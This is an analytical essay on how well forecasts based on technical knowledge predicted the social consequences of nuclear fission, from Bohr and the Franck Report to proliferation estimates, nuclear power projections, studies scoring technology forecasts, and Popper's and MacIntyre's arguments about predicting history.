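Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in autumn 1943 and learned in England how far work on the bomb had progressed. Oppenheimer recalled in The New York Review of Books that Bohr saw the weapon would completely change war and expected an arms race with the Soviet Union. Bohr wanted Roosevelt to approach Stalin before the bomb was ready and offer cooperation in return for an "open world", in which no country could keep dangerous work secret.

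In a memorandum of July 1944, later published in part in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950), Bohr warned that without an agreement on control "any temporary advantage, however great" might be outweighed by a permanent menace to everyone's security. The arms race followed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Bohr based his warning on more than physics. According to Oppenheimer, Bohr had close friends in Russia and knew what the country was like, so he was certain that the wartime alliance would not last. In April 1944 he received a letter from one of these friends, the physicist Pyotr Kapitza, inviting him to work there, and concluded that the Soviets were interested in nuclear weapons or power.

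Bohr was less successful at predicting how leaders would respond. He wrote that there was good reason to think such an approach would be welcomed. Churchill disliked him, and in September 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt rejected what they took to be a proposal to tell the whole world about the bomb. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. Ord points out that little would have been lost by telling the Soviets, who already knew from their spies, but thinks it unclear whether telling them would have prevented the Cold War.

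Bohr also expected the bomb to become much easier to make. In March 1945 he thought simpler methods would probably come "within the very near future" and might allow any nation with great industrial resources to build one. In the 1960s Oppenheimer thought this had happened less than Bohr expected. By the end of 1964 only five countries had tested a bomb.

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, including Szilard, made a more detailed forecast in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. They also argued that the United States could not keep itself safe on its own. Secrecy would fail within a few years because scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts. The country could not control all the world's uranium,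 because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and would surely find some. Greater industrial strength would let the United States build more bombs but would not stop a sudden attack.

The Franck Report of June 1945 estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years later. The second estimate is harder to judge, because the Soviet Union tested a true hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the United States, but still had far fewer weapons.

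The technical forecast in the Franck Report of June 1945 was too cautious. The report predicted that in ten years a bomb might have the power of 20,000 tons of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb, dropped two months later, released the equivalent of about 21,000 tons.

Their social forecasts were worse. Polls had shown that Americans opposed using poison gas against Japan, and Franck and colleagues thought the public might object to the atomic bomb for similar reasons. But in a Gallup poll that August, 85 per cent approved of its use. Franck's group also believed that, without international control, the only effective protection would be to scatter the country's industry and the populations of its big cities. The United States never did this on anything like that scale.

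### Brodie on retaliation

Bernard Brodie was a 35-year-old Yale professor working on naval strategy when the United States bombed Hiroshima. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he stopped studying sea power within days and began a book on the new weapon. He edited it and wrote two of its chapters.

*The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, draft of February 1946) sets out what follows from the bomb's power. Brodie's best argument about defence uses the German flying bombs of 1944. On 28 August, the defence's best day of the campaign, the British shot down 97 of 101 and only four reached London, but four atomic bombs would have been a catastrophe. A defence that stops 96 per cent of missiles has a 66 per cent chance of stopping all of ten missiles (0.96¹⁰), but less than a 2 per cent chance of stopping all of a hundred. A defence good enough for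 ordinary bombs would therefore probably fail against a large atomic attack.

He also argued that a lead in numbers would matter less than in earlier wars. If 2,000 bombs are enough to destroy an enemy's economy, a country with 6,000 has little advantage over one with 2,000. He thought other countries would be able to produce bombs in quantity within five to ten years.

The scientists who built the bomb mostly saw it as a weapon for aggressors. Oppenheimer said so publicly, and Franck and colleagues thought that the temptation to strike first might be overwhelming. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this holds only if the attacker need not fear retaliation. An attack is worthwhile if:

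G > p × L

In simplified form, Brodie's reasoning compares what an attacker gains with what it would lose if the victim hit back, weighted by the probability that the victim can do so. If the loss is twenty times the gain, a 5 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to cancel the expected gain. Brodie wrote that retaliation need not be certain, and that an attacker only has to believe there is a good chance of it. He concluded that the main purpose of armed forces, which had been to win wars, must from then on be to avert them.

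Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy, quotes Brodie's view that the bomb might deter direct attacks on great powers without preventing the political crises that lead to wars. The Cold War fit this view well, with crises over Berlin and Cuba but no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

Brodie also made technical mistakes. In the draft he doubted that the bomb's power would increase enormously, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb six years later. This didn't weaken his main conclusion, because a bigger bomb only increases L. Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie at the Beginning* (2014) concedes that some of his predictions were wrong but holds that nobody was more prescient about the nuclear future.

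### Forecasts from the same physics that failed

In 1940, the year of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, the Caltech physicist R. M. Langer also considered how uranium-235 would change the world. As Brown and Duguid recount in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), he predicted that every house would have its own supply for heat and light. He thought a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power the family car, though most families would prefer to travel by rocket. He also expected class, privilege, cities and nations to disappear, leaving one community spread evenly over the earth. He admitted that nobody had worked any of this out, but called the remaining problems "difficulties of detail".

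Others made similar promises after the war. A 1945 book predicted that carmakers would replace all 30 million registered American cars with atomic ones within a few years. President Eisenhower looked forward to "zero cost" fuel for generating electricity, which would give rich and poor countries equal access to cheap energy.

Brown and Duguid blame the failure of Langer's forecast on technological determinism, which led him to leave out military interests, budgets, public protest and the coal and gas industries. This is only partly fair, because much of the forecast was bad engineering. A sceptical physicist who knew nothing about politics could have pointed out that a reactor in a car needs heavy shielding to protect the passengers.

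The promise of free electricity also leaves out the cost of the power station, a flaw that has little to do with society. Suppose fuel makes up 40 per cent of the cost of electricity from coal. Free fuel would save 40 per cent if nothing else changed. But if a nuclear plant raised the other costs by half, from 60 to 90 per cent of the original total, the saving would be only 10 per cent. Uranium's energy content is little help in predicting the price of electricity unless one also knows what the power station costs.

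R. B. Roberts and J. B. H. Kuper were more careful than Langer and expected very little from the same physics that led him to expect a utopia. Atomic Insights' *Myth Buster* reproduces a *New York Times* column of October 1939 in which they compared uranium with coal. A pound of uranium oxide cost about as much as a ton of coal and contained 8.5 times as much usable energy. But they expected the price to rise with demand, since replacing American coal would increase uranium consumption by 15,000 per cent. They also saw no evidence that a chain reaction would really happen, but one did within about three years.

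Langer's prediction of a classless society is the best evidence for Brown and Duguid's argument. Even if every house and car had its own reactor, class and privilege would not have vanished, because people could still have owned very different amounts of land, money and other property.

### Where does the line fall?

One might conclude that physics settles the consequences that hold in almost any setting, and that the rest depend on politics. The forecasts give a rough idea of how much a forecaster has to know about the setting for each consequence:

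| Consequence | What it requires of the setting | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One bomb can wreck the centre of a city | almost nothing | correct |
| Cities cannot be defended | an attacker with many bombs and the means to deliver them | correct once both sides had many |
| The secret will not last | at least one other capable country that wants the bomb | Soviet test after four years |
| Rivals will match each other | states that distrust each other and have no protector | correct for the great powers, not for most states |
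| The fear of retaliation will prevent attack | a known attacker, bombs that survive a first strike, leaders who care about their losses | no nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state so far |
| Who builds it first and whom they attack | the whole course of a particular war | Frisch and Peierls feared Germany |
| How the public will react | the mood of a country at the time | Franck and colleagues were wrong |

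The proposed line is therefore roughly right, but the distinction is one of degree. The incentive to match a rival is the most doubtful of the supposedly universal consequences. Canada took part in the wartime project but never built its own bomb. Japan and West Germany had the industry to build one but relied on American protection. A forecaster who assumed that every capable state would want to match its neighbours would have predicted far too many nuclear powers.

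Most of the successful forecasts say what people will *not* be able to do, such as shelter a city, keep the secret or shoot down every bomber. Physics can rule options out, but it is much less useful for predicting which of the remaining ones people will choose. Several writers started from the claim that there was no defence and reached different answers, so they can't all have derived them from the physics. Frisch and Peierls recommended a counter-threat, Heinlein imagined a world dictatorship, and Bohr wanted an open world. Franck and colleagues wanted international control or, failing that, scattered cities, and Brodie wanted forces that could retaliate.

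Scientists disagreed in the same way about the effects of using the bomb on Japan. Ord reports that Edward Teller thought its use might show people how terrible the weapon was and so make peace more likely, while most of the atomic scientists feared that it would set a precedent. Both effects are plausible, and the design of the bomb has no bearing on which is stronger.

### How much did the forecasters already know?

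The successful forecasters also knew a lot about the setting. Frisch and Peierls wrote during a war with Germany and feared a German bomb. Brodie wrote after Hiroshima, when he knew that the bomb worked, what it had cost, how much of a city it destroyed and who had it. He also relied on there being only two or three great powers, so that the victim of an attack would know whom to blame.

A defender of technological forecasting might fairly reply that Frisch and Peierls could have replaced "Germany" with "a hostile power" and kept most of their argument. This assumes little, since there has nearly always been a hostile power somewhere. Any government could still have learned from the revised memorandum that it could not shelter its cities and might want a bomb of its own, but a government at peace would not have learned how urgent the matter was or whom to fear.

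Knowledge of other countries made a measurable difference to forecasts of when the Soviet Union would build the bomb. General Groves knew as much as anyone about how hard the bomb was to make. In 1945 he said it would be a problem for the nation's grandchildren, apparently meaning that the Soviet Union would need many years to copy it. *What the Atomic Bomb Revealed* reports that military leaders looked down on the Russians, while many of the atomic scientists had studied alongside Russians in Germany and knew how able they were. The scientists' forecast was much closer to the truth. Soviet spies helped it a little, since by Ord's account they probably saved their country a year or two. Without them, the first Soviet test might have come in 1950 or 1951, still well within the lifetime of Groves's generation.

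## How accurate have forecasts based on technical capability been?

General Groves's prediction about the Soviet bomb was one of dozens. After August 1945, everyone knew an atomic bomb would work. The Americans knew exactly how to make one and had only one serious rival to watch. The historian Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that this made the question much easier than most technology forecasts, so people with good technical knowledge should have done well.

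### When would the Soviet Union have a bomb?

The estimates that Gordin collects range from two years to never. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, the CIA historian Steury (2005) traces the official estimates.

| Forecaster | When | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | about 1951 |
| General Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 |
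| US intelligence analysts | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| Arthur Compton, who had run the bomb project's Chicago laboratory | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| CIA | July 1948 | probably mid-1953 |
| Outcome | | 29 August 1949 |

Nearly everyone expected the first Soviet atomic test to come later than it did, and the official US forecast became less accurate with further study. The analysts began with a range of 1950 to 1953 and then settled on 1953. They repeated that estimate in a report dated 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

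Groves made one of the worst forecasts of when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb, partly because he knew that a secret Anglo-American trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. The CIA's analysts also relied on estimates of uranium supply, because pre-war geological surveys showed little good ore in the Soviet Union. The United States had access to ore that was at least half uranium, while some Soviet ore contained only 1 or 2 per cent, so a ton of uranium required 50 to 100 tons of it. The Soviets mined the poor ore anyway. An estimate of a country's usable uranium therefore depends on how much effort its government will put into mining, as well as on geology.

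The analysts had evidence that their guess was wrong. In January 1947 they learned that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Pure calcium can turn uranium ore into metal, and Steury says that so much of it could have had no other use. The shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts calculated that this would supply two large plutonium reactors. Their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves was too low to support such a programme, but they kept it. In July 1948 they decided that the reserves were larger after all. But in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the memorandum reporting this, they raised only the number of bombs they expected and still thought a bomb before mid-1950 was not even "remotely possible".

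The analysts also used the American project as a timetable for the Soviet bomb. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had at best a small reactor, like the one Fermi had started in December 1942. The Americans had needed another 31 months to test a bomb, so the analysts gave January 1950 as the earliest date. But the first Soviet reactor had started in December 1946, and 31 months from then is July 1949, a month before the Soviet test. The American project was therefore a good guide to the Soviet pace, though Steury thinks it was a poor one. The analysts started counting too late, and they treated the American pace as the worst case when the Soviets roughly matched it.

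Whether the Soviets could match that pace was largely a political question. Groves doubted that a ruined economy could build a nuclear industry, and Gordin thinks Groves identified the right obstacles, since problems with uranium and heavy industry, along with the needs of civilians, did slow the project. But Groves left out Stalin, who could make an impoverished population go without and take factories from Central and Eastern Europe. He also seems to have ignored the Soviet spies in his own project. The physicists forecast more accurately partly because they gave less weight to obstacles Stalin could overcome by force.

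Some of the error came from ignorance. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reports that many Americans believed Soviet work had begun only after the war, until two RAND researchers showed otherwise, mostly by using published Soviet journals. Many forecasters also never defined "having a bomb", which could mean having a reactor, a first test or a stockpile. Gordin notes that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949.

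### How many countries would build one?

In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy said that "because of new inventions" 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a "nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964. Five had tested a bomb by then. In March 1963, as president, he warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Counting Israel, which has never announced its weapons, seven countries had them at the end of 1975 and nine have them today.

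The 1960 forecast was about capacity and the 1963 one was about weapons, yet the numbers hardly changed. They are about right as a count of the countries that had, or would soon have, the industry and scientists to build a bomb. Most of those countries never built one, for reasons that no list of reactors would reveal:

- South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the 1970s and gave it up when the United States, which guaranteed its defence, threatened to reconsider the alliance.
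- Sweden had no such ally and worked towards a bomb for about twenty years. But the governing party was divided, the armed forces wanted the money for other weapons, and in 1968 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.
- South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as the wars on its borders and the apartheid system were ending.

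The political scientist Etel Solingen has proposed a more general explanation, that governments relying on foreign trade and investment to stay in power have more to lose from a weapons programme than inward-looking ones do.

Specialist knowledge seems to improve some forecasts. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) checked predictions that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think. The study also can't separate the effect of the specialists' political knowledge from that of their technical knowledge.

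Tetlock and colleagues also give the standard formula for how a yearly risk f adds up over T years:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

For the number of countries with the bomb to rise from 4 in 1963 to 15 by 1975, 11 more had to build one within twelve years. If 20 countries were able to do so in 1963, a round number for illustration, each needed a yearly probability of about 6.4 per cent. Only China, India and Israel built one, which implies about 1.3 per cent. On this assumption, governments with the technical capability chose to use it at about a fifth of the rate the warning implied.

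Kennedy's 1963 warning was conditional. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and said that the weapons would spread "unless we are successful". A partial test ban followed within months and the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later, so nobody knows how accurate his forecast would have been without them. In a report on technology forecasting, the US National Academies note that a forecast need not be accurate to be successful. Treaties don't excuse the 1960 forecast, which was due before any could have made much difference.

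### How much nuclear power would there be in 2000?

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but it had just under 100. In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency forecast more than 4,000 gigawatts worldwide by 2000, when the actual figure was about 350. Both forecasts came from planning documents, which were far more sober than Langer's vision of a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter.

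European forecasts were also far too high. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1967 forecast that installed power in the European Economic Community would rise from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. This must mean nuclear power, because the Community's total capacity was already many times 3,700 megawatts. The forecast implies growth of almost 17 per cent a year for 30 years. In 2000, the six countries that made up the Community in 1967 had about 90,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, most of it in France.

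The American planners expected demand for electricity to keep growing quickly and nuclear plants to be the cheapest way to meet it. American electricity use had been growing by about 7 per cent a year. At that rate it would have multiplied by 6.6 between 1972 and 2000, but it little more than doubled. This difference accounts for a factor of about three in the twelvefold error. The oil crises of the 1970s made energy expensive, and people learned to use less. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) cites a review of American energy forecasts from 1950 to 1980, which found that forecasters often underestimated surprises of this kind.

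The remaining factor of four came from nuclear power's share of the market. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the cost of American nuclear electricity roughly doubled or tripled, and that official and expert forecasts of that cost were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors.

France shows how much the growth of nuclear power depended on its setting. It built the same basic type of reactor as the United States, at first under an American licence. But France had little coal, oil or gas of its own, and a single state-owned utility ordered dozens of nearly identical plants. In 2000 France got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, compared with a fifth in the United States. A forecaster in 1972 who relied only on technical knowledge of light-water reactors would have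 had no reason to expect such different results.

### What happens when researchers check many forecasts?

Three famous forecasts are a poor sample, because people remember the spectacular failures. Muehlhauser, who studied the question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on a few prescient forecasts or a few embarrassing ones. Several researchers have tried to avoid this problem by scoring whole collections of forecasts.

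The best-known collection of forecasts is the list of 100 "very likely" innovations in *The Year 2000* (1967), by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright asked eight technical experts to rate each one from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and counted it as correct if the average was 2 or better. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied a stricter test to forecasts from 16 documents, including the same book. The event had to happen within 30 per cent of the forecast's length from the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examined predictions from the 1990s about weapons in 2020. O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts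 and Assessments* gives results by field for the older American predictions that Wise compared with events.

| Study | Forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions from 1890 to 1940, in 18 fields | 45% correct in the median field, from 18% for housing to 78% for new materials |
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | about 45% correct |
| Mullins | 423 forecasts of ten years or more | 36% on time |
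| Mullins, *The Year 2000* only | 32 forecasts | 38% on time |
| Kott and Perconti | military technology for 2020 | average accuracy 0.76 |

The military result looks much better, but it is an average of experts' accuracy ratings, so it isn't directly comparable with the share of forecasts counted as correct. Mullins's test is also stricter, and Szilard's six-year forecast of the Soviet bomb, one of the best, would have failed it by about four months.

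A success rate of 45 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how difficult the forecasts were, but it is low compared with what Kahn and Wiener expected. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the items on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, adopts Albright's scores and considers whether that statement was a claim about probability. The book also listed "less likely" innovations, on which Kahn and Wiener would have bet at odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1. The top of that range is a probability of 83 per cent, so they must have thought the items on the main list were even more likely. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

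### Whether, when and with what effect

Mullins's figures make it possible to separate the question of whether something happened from the question of when. Of the 423 forecast events, 236 (56 per cent) had happened by the time of the study, but only 152 had happened on time. The five main methods of forecasting differed a good deal:

| Method | Forecasts | Happened at all | Happened on time |
|---|---|---|---|
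| Extrapolating numerical trends | 78 | 67% | 49% |
| Describing trends in words | 36 | 69% | 42% |
| Computer models | 107 | 59% | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 50% | 31% |
| Asking experts | 58 | 33% | 17% |

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. The study used a sample of 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy. In Mullins's data, experts were the worst at both.

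The earlier result is probably the better guide to how accurate experts are in general, because almost all the expert forecasts in the later study came from a single 1964 RAND report. Some of these were also very hard to score. One predicted that soldiers would have a light personal rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. The finding that forecasts based on numerical trends predicted dates well is more reliable, because it appeared in both studies.

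Two of Mullins's other conclusions are weaker than they look. Mullins concludes that every method beats a random guess, which would succeed 21 per cent of the time, but the experts succeeded only 17 per cent of the time. The statistical test could show only that a method was clearly worse than guessing, so passing it doesn't show that the method was better. Mullins also concludes that forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded as often as forecasts for ten. But a 30-year forecast could miss by nine years and still count as a success, while a ten-year forecast could miss by only three, so the longer forecasts could have much larger errors at the same success rate. Fye and colleagues found that shorter forecasts were more accurate.

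There is much less evidence about forecasts of a technology's effects. Wise found them significantly less accurate than forecasts of the technical changes themselves. *Futurism's Track Record*, an essay based on reading many old predictions, reports the same pattern, though only as an impression: past futurists were fairly good at predicting what would be feasible, often too early on dates, and poor at predicting long-term social consequences. The impression about dates conflicts with Fye and colleagues, who found that forecasters were as likely to be too late as too early.

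Predictions about society are also harder to score. Muehlhauser gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions. If researchers have to exclude more predictions about social effects than about devices, published success rates will overstate forecasters' accuracy.

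One of the worst-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's list was the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. Engineers in both the United States and the Soviet Union had shown that a nuclear explosion can dig a very large hole, but the public did not want the fallout, and governments had signed a treaty that restricted it. Human hibernation, which the panel rated just as badly, failed because nobody worked out how to do it.

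### The case for extrapolating trends

Albright found that forecasts about computers and communications were about 80 per cent correct, while those in every other field were at most about 50 per cent correct. A likely reason is that computing had unusually steady trends to extrapolate. Farmer and Lafond have worked out how far a forecaster can trust such trends.

Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Logarithms are convenient because a steady percentage fall in cost becomes a straight line. The forecaster estimates the drift from past data and extends the line. If s is the typical size of a yearly shock, h is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes, then the variance of the forecast error is roughly:

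s² × (h + h²/m)

The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate and would make the forecast uncertain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The second comes from misjudging the drift. The resulting error grows the further ahead the forecast goes, but shrinks with more data.

Solar panels have a drift of about 0.10 a year, meaning that their cost falls by roughly 10 per cent annually, and yearly shocks of about 0.15. With 20 past observations, a forecast for ten years ahead has this error:

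h + h²/m = 10 + 100/20 = 15

0.15² × 15 ≈ 0.34

√0.34 ≈ 0.58

The central forecast is that the cost will fall to 37 per cent of its present level. An error of 0.58 in the logarithm is a factor of about 1.8, so the range of one standard deviation either side runs from 21 to 66 per cent. Since the logarithm falls by 0.10 a year, the same error corresponds to nearly six years.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on the cost records of 53 technologies, including transistors and beer. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each using only the six years of data before it, and compared them with the actual costs. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, partly because years of fast progress tend to follow one another. Correcting for this raises the error in the solar example to about 0.78, or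 almost eight years.

Farmer and Lafond's results are still encouraging, because they used no information about wars, subsidies or the companies involved and could estimate in advance roughly how large their errors would be. For some technologies, the predicted dates are quite precise. Transistor costs had a drift of 0.50 and shocks of 0.24, so the simple formula gives a ten-year forecast an error of less than two years. The shocks were larger than for solar panels, but transistor costs fell so fast that even a large error in the predicted cost changed the date only slightly.

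The test favours technologies that succeeded. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period. One of these was nuclear electricity, which a planner in 1970 could not have known to leave out. Technologies that failed early are also unlikely to have left long cost records.

A cost forecast covers only part of what people want to know. A government could have used the formula to estimate when solar panels would probably reach a given price, but not to predict which country would make most of them. A steady trend may also depend on social conditions that have not yet changed. American electricity use grew steadily for decades until 1973, and the planners who extended that trend were using the method that scores best in the retrospective studies.

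### Why there was no such trend for fission

In the 1930s nobody could have applied this method to atomic energy. There were no past costs, so m was zero and the formula gives no answer. Fission depended on one discovery. If the yearly chance of a discovery is constant, the average remaining wait is as long after four fruitless years as it was at the start. Each year's solar panel costs help a forecaster judge how far there is to go, but failed experiments gave physicists no such measure.

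The one impressive trend in nuclear physics was the energy reached by Ernest Lawrence's cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles to break up nuclei. It rose from 80,000 electronvolts in 1931 to about 16 million in 1939. The neutrons that split uranium-235 most readily have less than one electronvolt of energy, and Fermi's group had been producing them since 1934 by slowing neutrons in paraffin wax. Forecasters would naturally have extended the cyclotron trend, and so would have wrongly expected atomic energy to come from ever more powerful machines.

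## Are there general reasons why technical knowledge cannot settle social outcomes?

Physicists in the early 1930s had no trend they could extend to predict fission, and the philosopher Karl Popper thought anyone trying to predict history was bound to be in a similar position. He argued that history depends on discoveries, which nobody can know before they are made. If Popper was right, one could dismiss most long-range predictions without studying any particular technology. Technological determinists disagree, because they think technology largely determines what happens to a society. If they are right, the social setting matters far too little to support the case against forecasting from technology alone.

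### Can anyone predict future knowledge?

Popper was attacking "historicism", his name for theories such as Marxism that claim to have found the laws by which societies develop. Popper, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), argues roughly as follows:

1. What people come to know strongly affects the course of history.
2. No scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the course of history.

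Popper concludes that there can be no science of history comparable to theoretical physics. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the reasoning with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation but could not have known how much people would later learn about growing food.

Popper defends the second premise by saying that anyone who could predict tomorrow's knowledge would already have it today. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that people will know later but do not know now, nobody has it now. Someone could still correctly predict what scientists will come to accept, but Popper's definition would not count that as future knowledge. The article does predict many surprises, because there have been so many in the past. That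 is a good reason to expect them, but it is evidence from experience, not the proof Popper claimed to have.

McDonough points out that Popper still allowed social scientists to predict, as economists do, that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. Such conditional forecasts are also the main remedy that critics of technology forecasting propose.

Popper's argument also supports those critics only awkwardly, because it attributes the difficulty of prediction to science itself, whereas the third premise attributes it to money, war, chance and particular people. If a forecaster in 1933 had somehow obtained a physics textbook from 1945, Popper's objection would no longer have applied to the physics, but the forecaster still would not have known which country would build the bomb.

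### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed the argument in *After Virtue* (1981), using an example he credits to Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the forecaster invents it by describing the rim, the spokes and the axle.

MacIntyre applied this only to inventions that consist in "the elaboration of a radically new concept", as quoted in *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom* (2023). Flying machines don't count, because people already had the concepts of a bird and a machine.

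The example works for the wheel because a clear description is most of the invention. But describing a natural process does not show that it happens, so when Ida Noddack described fission in 1934, she had not discovered it. The University of Turku post gives a second version of the argument that fits her case better. If a theory implies an effect that nobody has observed, scientists who do not yet believe in the effect do not have enough reason to believe the theory. Once they have observed the effect, they may believe the theory, but it is too late to predict the effect.

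This version treats belief as all or nothing. If a theory T implies a discovery D, then probability theory requires:

P(D) ≥ P(T)

A physicist who gives a theory a 50 per cent chance of being true must give whatever it predicts at least a 50 per cent chance of existing. Such forecasts are usable, and governments have spent billions acting on them. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found it in 2012 with an accelerator built partly to look for it. When Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that heavy nuclei might split under neutron bombardment, she gave her colleagues no theory that predicted it.

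The main reply to Popper and MacIntyre is that a forecaster can identify an invention by what it does, without knowing how it works. Mises Wire gives the example of people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television but could not have built a set. In 1934, Lev Landau similarly specified the kind of nuclear reaction that would release atomic energy. A forecaster can also predict that researchers will settle a question, without predicting the answer. The University of Turku post gives the example of fusion experiments, which governments fund because the results should show whether fusion power is economically viable.

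A forecaster can even study the effects of a device that does not exist. The New World's *Predicting the traffic jam, not the automobile* gives the example of the Mars500 project, in which volunteers lived in prolonged confinement so that researchers could observe the psychological effects of a long space flight without needing a working Mars rocket.

But forecasters still have to assume a social setting, and they may take it from their own time. In the 1920s, J. B. S. Haldane and Julian Huxley discussed what would happen if artificial wombs replaced pregnancy. According to The New World, they welcomed the freedom this would give women but worried that the "right kind of people" would have too few children. They combined a technology that still does not exist for human beings with the eugenics of their own decade.

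MacIntyre's other reasons for thinking society unpredictable are more useful here. People cannot predict their own decisions, rivals have good reason to mislead each other, and trivial accidents can have large effects. In 1939 even Roosevelt could not have said whether he would approve a full bomb programme, because nobody had yet given him the evidence he would base that decision on, and a physicist watching from outside was even less able to predict it.

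None of this makes society unpredictable in principle. *Social Emergence and Unpredictability* (Lohse, 2024) rejects three arguments for that stronger claim, including one from chaos theory. It discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's model, in which two types of people live on a grid and move only if too many of their neighbours, say more than 70 per cent, are of the other type. The neighbourhoods become segregated even though nobody wants that much segregation. Nobody can deduce the final pattern directly from the rules, but a computer can run the model in seconds and produce the pattern before it happens in a real city.

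Lohse asks only for rough predictions with some probability attached, which is a reasonable standard. But meeting it in Schelling's model requires knowing what the residents want. Similarly, meeting it for a new technology would require knowing what governments, companies and users want, which measurements of the technology's performance do not include.

### Do machines make history?

*Technological or Media Determinism* (Chandler, 1995) calls technological determinism the most popular theory of how technology and society are related, though many sociologists use the term as an insult. Critics often quote Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with an industrial capitalist, but many Marxists deny that he was a determinist.

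The best-known careful defence is the economist Robert Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He argues that technology develops in a fairly fixed order because each step needs the knowledge and manufacturing skill that earlier steps provide, so the steam-mill had to follow the hand-mill. As evidence, he notes that several people often make the same discovery independently and that technology does not make great leaps ahead. He also claims that each technology imposes certain social arrangements. A steam-powered factory, for example, needs engineers, supervisors and workers who arrive on time, whoever owns it.

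Heilbroner qualified both claims heavily. He accepted that societies decide how much invention to encourage and in which direction, and he thought technology had this much power mainly under capitalism, where nobody was in charge of it. His order of steps also has no dates. It implies that nobody could have built an atomic bomb before discovering the neutron, but it cannot be used to predict whether the bomb would take 13 years after that or 50.

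The hand-mill is a poor example of technology determining society, because feudal lords were already there and chose which kind of mill they wanted. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Marx and the Machine* (1984), notes that the historian Marc Bloch found lords trying to suppress hand-mills. They preferred a central water-mill, where they could collect dues from everyone who brought grain.

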